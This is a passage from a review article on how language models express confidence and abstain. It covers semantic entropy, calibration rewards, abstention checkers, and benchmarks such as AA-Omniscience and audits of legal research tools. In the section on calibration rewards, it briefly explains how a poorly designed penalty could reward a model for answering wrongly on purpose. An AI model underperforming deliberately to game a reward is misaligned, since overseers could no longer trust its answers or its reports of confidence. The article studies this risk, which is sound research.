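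Recalibration would not remove the gap in separation, because it changes the numbers without changing their order. GPT-4o's verbal rating is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 55% of the time, counting ties as half. A developer can easily correct a model that reports 90% confidence when it should report 60%, but it is much harder to help one that reports 90% for right and wrong answers alike.

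But verbal confidence still predicted abstention after the researchers took computed confidence into account. They conclude that the two measures are partial readings of a richer internal state. When they trained a simple program to predict from Gemma's internal numbers whether its answer was right, the program's separation was only 0.59, against 0.62 for computed confidence. A more elaborate program might do better, but this result gives no sign that Gemma has hidden knowledge of its own errors that a better prompt could bring out.

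Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that one of the company's Claude models declined to answer by default, which they found by tracing its internal computations. Recognising a name suppressed this default and let the model answer. This signal usually works, because familiar names tend to come with known facts, but it fails when the model recognises the name and doesn't know the requested fact. The model then invents one. If professional questions work the same way, the risk would be greatest for moderately well-known cases, drugs and companies, rather than completely obscure ones.

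### What verbal confidence is worth to a user

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, measured how useful verbal confidence is for deciding when to rely on an answer. Their Behavioral Alignment Score imagines a user with a confidence threshold t who accepts an answer only if the model's stated confidence s is at least t. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), the penalty that makes t the break-even point. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a simple result:

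- A right answer scores s.
- A wrong answer scores s + ln(1 − s).

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.90 points and a wrong one loses 1.40. At 99%, a wrong answer loses 3.62. A model that always reports zero confidence scores zero, so a negative score means that users with varying confidence thresholds would on average do better to ignore the model. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would lose infinitely many points, so testers have to cap confidence just below 100%, and the choice of cap can change the result a lot.

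Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including the following four, on SimpleQA and on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | Calibration error | BAS | MedQA: right | Calibration error | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.53 | −0.48 | 92.1% | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 0.71 | −1.30 | 91.3% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.68 | −2.97 | 84.0% | 0.04 | 0.57 |
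| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 0.84 | −3.63 | 80.8% | 0.14 | 0.39 |

All twelve models had negative scores on SimpleQA, with calibration errors from 0.49 to 0.84, but most of them looked well calibrated on MedQA. GPT-4o seems to have reported roughly 90% confidence on both tests, which happened to match its accuracy on MedQA. Its average confidence must have been between 88% and 95% on MedQA, and it was about 92% on SimpleQA, assuming GPT-4o was overconfident at every level. Good calibration on MedQA therefore may not mean that a model understands the limits of its medical knowledge. A hospital that saw only the MedQA result could badly misjudge how GPT-4o would behave on questions about rare conditions.

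BAS can also differ between models with similar calibration error. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had calibration errors of 0.68 and 0.69, but Llama scored −2.97 on BAS and Mistral scored −1.26. More of Llama's errors came with near-total certainty.

Llama's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25 when Wu and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for three candidate answers, with a probability for each, and took the one Llama rated most likely. The new score is still negative but far less harmful, and the model's accuracy hardly changed.

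They also recalibrated the confidence figures on a separate set of questions. Llama's calibration error fell from 0.68 to 0.015 and its BAS rose to 0.02, but a model that is right 19.4% of the time and reports 19.4% confidence in every answer would get the same BAS. The same calculation for Phi-4 gives 0.004, exactly its BAS after recalibration. Users could therefore learn from the recalibrated figures to distrust these models on SimpleQA, which is useful, but the figures did little to show them which answers to trust.

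### Comparing several answers to the same question

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, this measure, called semantic entropy, is the sum of −p · ln p over all the groups.

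Suppose you ask a model ten times how long an injured person has to sue. "Two years", "24 months" and "within two years of the injury" belong in one group because they mean the same thing. The entropy is zero if all ten answers fall in that group, and 0.33 if nine do and the other is "one year". If the answers split five, three and two among different deadlines, the entropy is 1.03, and the user should check. Unlike token probabilities, this entropy doesn't depend on how many ways there are to word a claim.

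The method is designed for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, note that consistent errors can escape any check based on agreement. If most of the training text gives an old filing deadline, all ten answers may repeat it, and the entropy will be zero. This is a particular concern for professionals because laws and clinical guidelines change while older texts stay in circulation. Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

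A small experiment by Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, shows a similar check failing. The check averages three scores: agreement among three sampled answers, similarity to the answer given when the question is reworded, and overlap with the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45. In ten test items, two supplied sources contradicted each other and the correct response was to abstain. GPT-4o tended to pick one source and repeat its claim consistently, in words that matched the text, so seven of the ten answers passed the check.

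A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all ten failures, but it also led GPT-4o to decline one of ten questions that the text did answer. These rates are only illustrative, since the test used ten questions of each type and models from 2024 or earlier. The failure is easy to understand, though, because agreement measures whether a model is consistent, and a model can consistently take one side of a dispute.

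### Rewarding honest confidence in training

The methods so far leave the model as it is. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a reward for this that combines correctness with the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through the extreme cases. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. By the same formula, a wrong answer at full confidence loses 1.

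If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The model's expected reward is highest when the confidence it reports, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², so an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. The model therefore also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

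That second property matters because a careless reward could teach a model to fail on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. Under the Brier reward, its reward is zero, so trying is always better. Some other calibration penalties lack this safeguard. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer that is 50% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the zero for a deliberate error. Any answer less than about 65% likely to be right has the same problem. This danger may be mostly theoretical for now. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that the original experiments included rewards a model could exploit this way but found no concrete evidence of it on practical datasets.

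Other researchers have varied the idea. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a medical model with a reward that is high when the model expresses high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. Mathematical proofs show that reporting confidence honestly is the best policy under rewards of this kind. They don't show that training on a limited set of questions will produce that policy, or that it will hold for questions of a different type.

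### Training abstention or checking the answers

Even when a model reports its confidence, someone still has to decide when it should abstain. Terven and colleagues compared two ways of automating that decision on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. They either trained the model itself to reply "IDK" (I don't know) or left it unchanged and trained a separate checker to decide which of its answers to show.

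Models answered short factual questions without search, and their answers were scored at a confidence threshold t. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and an abstention scored zero. This is the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues on a different scale.

Training made the model abstain more often. When Terven and colleagues only stated the threshold in the prompt, the untrained model answered 79% of questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA and got 43% of those answers wrong. After reinforcement learning, it answered between 28% and 46%, depending on which of four training versions was used, and got between 22% and 31% of those answers wrong. But the ranking of the four versions changed from one training run to the next, and all four scored worse on average than a simple filter based on P(True), recalibrated on 500 questions.

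The difficulty comes partly from how the reward works. In this kind of training, the algorithm samples several replies to a question and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. If every sampled reply is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all their scores by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The model learns about the penalty for an error only when some of the sampled replies are abstentions.

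An earlier experiment by the same team is relevant to Kalai and colleagues' claim that right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing. The team trained three small models with a right-or-wrong reward and again with a reward that penalised errors. When errors were penalised in scoring, the models trained with penalties scored 0.13 to 0.45 points higher per question than those trained without them. This supports the claim, at least for small models. However, the models trained with penalties all scored between −0.04 and 0.03, close to the zero that a model would get by abstaining on every question.

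The separate checker gave the clearest gain. Terven and colleagues took four of the model's answers to each of 2,000 training questions, trained the checker to predict which were right, and then recalibrated it on 500 more questions. On TriviaQA it let through 31% of answers on average, of which 14.5% were wrong. The P(True) filter let through 20%, of which 23% were wrong. The three runs to train the checker took less than two hours, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

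Their results also show the downside of abstaining. The table restates them per 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The last two columns give the total score if a right answer earns one point and an error loses either one point or five.

| System | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold stated in prompt | 794 | 453 | 341 | 112 | −1,252 |
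| Checker, threshold 0.65 | 409 | 343 | 66 | 277 | 13 |
| Checker, threshold 0.85 | 209 | 185 | 24 | 161 | 65 |

Raising the checker's threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 removes 42 errors along with 158 correct answers. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than about four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Someone brainstorming might prefer the lower threshold, while a pharmacist looking up a dose would want the higher one. Even at the higher threshold, the pharmacist would get no answer to about four in five questions, and more than one in ten of the answers it gave would be wrong.

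The checker did much worse on NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions, when Terven and colleagues used it without recalibration. Only 54% of the answers it let through were right at the 0.65 threshold, and only 66% at 0.85. It still ranked answers better than the P(True) filter, with a separation of 0.79 against 0.65, but its probabilities were no longer reliable. Averaged over both thresholds, it scored below a system that always abstained.

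Strict marking accounts for part of this. The automatic grader accepted only listed answers, and a partial review found 19 NQ-Open replies that it had wrongly marked as errors. With those corrections, the score was too close to zero to show whether the checker was better or worse than abstaining on every question. Still, if confidence scores can lose their calibration between two sets of short factual questions, a checker calibrated on general knowledge may not work in a professional field such as tax law.

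### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

Many organisations use a model through a supplier's interface and can't retrain it or see its probabilities. Their simplest remedy is to tell the model to say "I don't know" when unsure, but the effect varies widely between models. *I-CALM* tested this instruction on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of them, while GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. When the researchers made GPT-5 mini guess on the questions it had declined, they found it had withheld more than half of the answers it could have got right.

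In their own prompt, the researchers ask the model for its confidence, state a payoff for each outcome, and add five principles, including "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns 0.4. To maximise its expected score, a model would have to answer only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right.

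With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. By abstaining, it avoided 64% of its errors and kept 81% of its correct answers. Removing the request for a confidence number cut the share of questions answered to 25%, while removing the payoffs raised it to 76%, so asking for a confidence number apparently makes the model more willing to answer, and the payoffs make it more cautious.

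The prompt's advantage over simpler methods is uneven across models. The researchers compared it with ranking the answers by verbal confidence and keeping the same number. They measured the quality of abstention as the share of would-be errors the model withheld minus the share of would-be right answers it withheld. They report that the prompt improved this measure by an average of 28.7%. It scored 78% higher for Llama and 16% higher for Gemini, but 8% lower for GPT-5 mini, than ranking by verbal confidence did.

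Tests with extreme payoffs suggest that models don't use the stated points to calculate whether to answer. Using a version of the prompt without the principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. With that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but GPT-5 mini's error rate among its answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. The researchers also tried awarding 40 points for abstaining and only 1 for a right answer, so a score-maximising model should always abstain. The error rate fell to 28.5%, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of the answers it could get right.

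The payoffs therefore work more like a general hint to be careful than like numbers the model calculates with. This weakens the part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal that relies on a model adjusting its answers to a threshold stated in the question. GPT-5 mini became more cautious when the prompt mentioned a reward for abstaining, but an organisation couldn't set a 95% threshold this way and expect 95% of the answers to be right. It would have to measure the error rate on its own questions and adjust the prompt's wording until that rate was acceptable.

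### Long answers and the newest models

These experiments all use questions with short answers that a marker can check. Kumaran and colleagues allowed models to answer only with the number of an option, and *I-CALM* leaves long answers and answers with several claims to future work. A legal memorandum might make 50 claims. If each had an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 36%. A model that reported 36% confidence that the whole memorandum was right would be perfectly calibrated, but the lawyer still wouldn't know which claims to check. To be useful, the model would have to give its confidence in each claim.

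Leading laboratories now test for some of these faults before releasing a model and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes separate tests for invented facts, invented facts in other languages, and questions built on false premises. Tests of a finished model can measure how often it abstains, but they can't identify which part of its training led it to do so.

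Models' ability to abstain when they don't know an answer has not automatically improved as much as their knowledge. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often models answer wrongly when they should have abstained.

Anthropic's November 2026 card for the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise in which experts used the model on research problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Most said that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Yet the card calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. The kinds of calibration training described above would be hard to apply to this fault because they need examples marked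 right or wrong, and experts often disagree about whether an idea is new.

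## Tests that penalise wrong answers to factual questions

AA-Omniscience tests expert knowledge and deducts a point for every wrong answer but nothing for abstaining, which is the kind of marking Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 and publishes a running table of results. Scores have risen greatly in a year, but when the current leader doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. Which model looks best depends on how heavily errors count against it.

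### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions at launch, covering 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These fields account for 44% of US wages.

A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous, too similar to others or too easy. For example, many cases would have fitted a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer has little to do with knowing Python. To keep the test hard, Jackson and colleagues also tried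 the questions on models from many leading laboratories.

The test is closed-book, so models answer from memory without search or other tools. Models are told to give only the answer, and that it is better to admit not knowing than to be wrong. The prompt doesn't specify how much better, so each model in effect applies its own confidence threshold. This is why Kalai and colleagues wanted tests to state the threshold.

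Another model grades the replies. At launch this was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three main measures are:

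- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model that abstains on every question scores zero, as does one that gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The grading is strict in places. One example in the grader's instructions is a question about when a feature first appeared in NumPy, a Python library. The expected answer is version 1.5.0, and the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect, although the instructions describe it as correct but incomplete. Few people would call that a hallucination, so the hallucination rate probably includes some answers that are only imprecise.

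### What a hallucination rate of 4% means

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon got about 48% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 4%. The 4% applies only to the other 52% of questions, so Argon gave wrong answers to about 2% of all questions.

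Press reports often misstate the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Argon's successor as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions". But Voss also reports that the model got at least 45% of the questions right, so it was wrong on at most 4.2% of the other 55%, or 2.3% of all questions. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which would add up to 142% of the answers. Under the correct definition, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives roughly its published net score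 of 13.

The next table converts the hallucination rates of five models into more familiar error rates. Artificial Analysis' current results table, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is 57% of the 21% it did not get right, and at least half even allowing for rounding in the published figures. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 follows similarly from its net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50%. Claude 4.5 Haiku is an older, smaller model that Jackson and colleagues tested on the original questions. The last column leaves out abstentions and partially correct answers.

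| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025 questions) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Argon's hallucination rate happens to match the share of its answers that were wrong, because it got about half the questions right and made few errors. For other models the two figures can differ widely. Haiku's hallucination rate is less than half of Fable 5.2's, but Haiku gave more wrong answers than right ones. A user acting on the answers would be much safer with Fable 5.2, even allowing for some difference in the questions.

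A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate in the current table, at 8%.

The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 79 right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on nine. If it then learns the answers to those nine, it still makes only 12 errors, but its hallucination rate goes from 57% (12 of 21) to 100% (12 of 12). The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer, so it should not be used alone to compare models that know very different amounts.

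This quirk has some practical importance because Artificial Analysis includes the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of nine tests. AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This partly follows Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors in the main tests. But with Fable 5.2's figures, replacing one abstention in a hundred questions with a correct answer would add 0.10 points to the index for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for the higher hallucination rate. The net score doesn't have this problem, since a correct answer always raises it.

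### How scores have changed since launch

Of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested at launch, only three had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. This gives GPT-5 a net score of about −10, while Grok 4's was just above zero.

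The best model varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital that chose the top model overall would therefore have missed the one that scored highest on health questions. Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models knew more but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

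A developer can raise a model's score considerably just by making it guess less often when it doesn't know the answer, as Google's next two models show. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 shortly after the test's launch, when four of 40 models were above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same accuracy, 53%, but a hallucination rate of 50% instead of 88%. By the formula, that raises the net score to about 30.

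Anthropic's models improved in a different way. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of the questions right and 31% wrong, for a hallucination rate of 48%. Fable 5.2, with a net score of 67, gets 79% right and 12% wrong. It makes far fewer errors, but mainly because it can answer more questions correctly. When it doesn't have the right answer, it seems no more likely than its predecessor to say so.

The launch scores and the current ones aren't directly comparable. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had previously published, added new ones, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and switched to a different model as grader. Models scored two points lower on average on the new version (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the change of version can't explain a rise of more than 60 points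 in the best score.

The questions are also deliberately hard, so a tax adviser who asks Fable 5.2 mostly routine questions should see fewer than 12% wrong answers, though one who asks only about obscure rules might see more. Jackson and colleagues report no scores for human experts, so the test can't show whether a specialist would do better from memory, although specialists would usually look such facts up.

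### How the ranking depends on the cost of a mistake

In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which is too lenient where an error can do serious harm. A penalty of 9 points per error corresponds to the 90% confidence threshold in Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Readers can use the published figures to rescore the models with that penalty or any other.

Gemini 4 Carbon's results depend on how much reasoning the user allows before it answers. At medium effort its hallucination rate is 4%, the lowest in the current table. But the 58% accuracy that Artificial Analysis published in October is for high effort, where the hallucination rate was 11%. At high effort it therefore gave wrong answers to 11% of the 42% of questions it didn't get right, or about 4.62% of all questions. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, its score is 58 − 9 × 4.62, or about 16. The same calculation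 for Fable 5.2 gives 79 − 9 × 12 = −29.

| Model | Penalty 1 (published net score) | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Abstaining on every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fable 5.2 is well ahead with a penalty of 1 and level with the two Gemini models with a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 9, Argon comes first although it answers the fewest questions correctly, and Fable 5.2 scores lower than a model that never answers would. Rounding in the published percentages could move the scores in the last column by up to nine points, but that would not change the order.

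Per hundred questions, Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers than Carbon and 7.4 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. An organisation would have to judge that ratio for itself, and it could easily differ between departments. A law firm might accept a higher risk of error when brainstorming arguments than when checking a filing deadline.

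The models were not told about a penalty of 9, so these scores describe how they behaved under a general instruction to prefer admitting ignorance. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if told the penalty, although GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model, hardly responded to a larger stated penalty in *I-CALM*. Better abstention would raise Fable 5.2's score a great deal. If a filter removed three-quarters of its errors but also a quarter of its right answers, the model would score about 32 with a penalty of 9, slightly above Argon. The published totals don't show whether Fable 5.2's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough for such a filter to work.

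### Search, and what short answers leave out

SimpleQA, the older set of short factual questions, is still useful for testing memory but much less useful for comparing models that can search the web. Each question has one short answer that doesn't change, so a weak model can look up the same fact as a strong one. Once most models can find most of the answers, their scores bunch near the top. The remaining differences depend heavily on the search engine and marking errors, and little on what each model knows.

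Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) avoids this by banning search, but many professionals use products that include it. Jackson and colleagues argue that memory still matters because a model has to know what to look for. They give the example of a user asking about "MCP" in a context where it clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. A model that doesn't recognise the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and read the wrong documents. A model that admits when it doesn't know something also has a better basis for deciding when to search. Both points are plausible, but a closed-book test doesn't measure how well a model searches or whether it reports the results accurately.

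Asking for the answer alone also hides how a model would express doubt to a user. In one of the grader's examples, a model's reply is that it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader marks the reply as not attempted. That is reasonable for a test of abstention, though a researcher might find the two names helpful. The score also doesn't distinguish a wrong answer that sounds certain from one that the model would have hedged if the prompt had allowed more words.

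Each model also answers each question only once. Jackson and colleagues found that total scores hardly changed over ten runs, but a stable total can hide different errors each time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested consistency on 544 easy prompts in groups of four related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. Most of the errors involved interpreting images, so the drop may not be the same size for written facts. Still, a firm that sends the same kind of question to a model every day needs to know how consistent the model is as well as its average accuracy.

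Short questions also leave out much of what makes professional work difficult. A memorandum contains many claims, and error rates in long answers with citations can differ considerably from those on single facts. The ranking of the models changes again on complete legal assignments, which require correct facts, sound reasoning and no important omissions. The questions in AA-Omniscience are all in English and many of the sources are from the US and the UK, so the results are a weaker guide to law or medicine elsewhere.

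The test also can't detect missing situational context, because every question had to have a single correct answer and include all the information needed to reach it, such as a software version number. A model could answer every question about limitation periods correctly and still give the wrong deadline to someone hurt by a bus who doesn't mention that the city owned it.

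## Tests of answers that cite sources, with and without search

Most AI products for professionals now include a search step to look up facts the model may get wrong. Search greatly reduces errors on well-documented topics. On specialised questions, it removes most invented sources, but many of the real sources cited in their place do not support the claims.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

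In retrieval, software turns the user's question into a search query. A search engine, or a program that compares the query's meaning with that of stored passages, returns the closest matches. The software adds these passages to the question, and the model then writes an answer, usually with citations. Retrieval should help most with facts that appear once or never in the training text, because the model can copy them from the passages instead of recalling them.

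The model still produces the answer, including the citations, one token at a time. Nothing in the process forces a sentence to agree with the passage it cites. Errors can enter at three points.

The search may return the wrong document. In law, a passage can match the question's wording and still come from the wrong state or from an overruled judgment. In one test, the legal research tool Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion restrictions with the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

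The model may also find the right document and misread it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a test of whether models can detect hallucinations, calls this a perception hallucination: the model plans correctly and calls the right tool, but then misinterprets, omits or distorts what the tool returns. In a legal search, for example, the model might present a losing party's argument as the court's ruling.

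Finally, the model may cite a real source that does not support its claim. In the same test of legal tools, a Westlaw product cited the federal bankruptcy rules for a provision they do not contain.

Retrieval works well when the web covers a topic thoroughly. On FActScore, a test that checks the individual facts in biographies, OpenAI reported hallucination rates from 3.7% to 37.7% for seven of its models with browsing off, and from 1.0% to 5.7% for five of those models with browsing on. Professional questions often concern topics that few web pages discuss, and results on those topics are much worse.

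### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy retrieval products, partly because models without search did badly on case law. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its answers and Llama 2 in 88%. Legal database suppliers presented retrieval as the solution, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

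Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, their 2024 audit of three commercial tools. They wrote 202 questions of four kinds: general legal research, questions about a particular jurisdiction or period, simple factual recall, and questions with a false premise. One false-premise question was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the US, though she had joined the majority.

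They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false, or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. A correct statement of law that cited an irrelevant case as support was therefore a hallucination. This rule is sensible for lawyers, who have to cite authority for what they tell a court. They counted refusals and answers without valid support as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43%.

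These rates make Ask Practical Law AI look better than it was, because they count its many incomplete answers. When incomplete answers are left out, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17 of every 82 answers, or 21%, and Westlaw's tool in 33 of every 75, or 44%. For Ask Practical Law AI, fewer than 40 of every 100 answers remain and 17 of those were hallucinations, so its rate was above 40%, similar to that of Westlaw's tool.

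The suppliers objected to the audit. An early version covered only Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, which complained that this was the wrong product for many of the questions. The company then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated more often. Thomson Reuters also said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. LexisNexis said its promise covered only the linked citations, which lead to real documents, not the whole answer.

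Thomson Reuters has a point about the questions. The audit deliberately included traps, so its rates shouldn't be read as error rates for routine research. But 90% accuracy still means that one answer in ten is wrong. The LexisNexis defence doesn't refute the main finding, because a link to a real case doesn't show that the case supports the answer.

### How HalluHard tests cited answers

HalluHard (Fan and colleagues, February 2026) extends this kind of test to other professions and to whole conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford audit. In one typical exam question, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and a witness wants to testify that the night before, the mechanic said he planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The question is whether the court can admit the testimony.

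A program wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30. The program wrote the medical questions from clinical guidelines, such as those of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so the model under test answers three times. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

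An automated judge then picks out the cited claims and searches the web for each source in up to five rounds. It can download whole pages and PDFs, from which it selects about 1,500 words that seem most relevant. A claim fails if the reference doesn't exist or has wrong details, or if the source doesn't fully support the claim. The judge doesn't check claims without citations, so the results describe only the cited part of an answer.

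Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looks for packages, imports and functions that don't exist. An answer fails if it contains even one. The coding figures are therefore shares of answers, while the other figures are shares of claims.

To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and sampled up to five claims per answer. That gives at most 1,500 claims per model in each field, enough to make differences of several percentage points meaningful.

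The grading is strict enough that the judge rejected one reference for giving the article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. A reader could still find that article easily, so some reference failures are harmless. But for law, the judge is instructed not to count a hallucination when a website blocks access to the source, which may hide some errors.

### Results with and without search

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed or, for coding, the percentage of answers that failed.

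| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Search helped most in research and medicine, where both models did very badly without it. It cut Opus's failures by about two-thirds in both fields. Search also helped Opus in law and GPT-5.2 in coding. Failures rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus in coding, but those increases could easily be due to chance.

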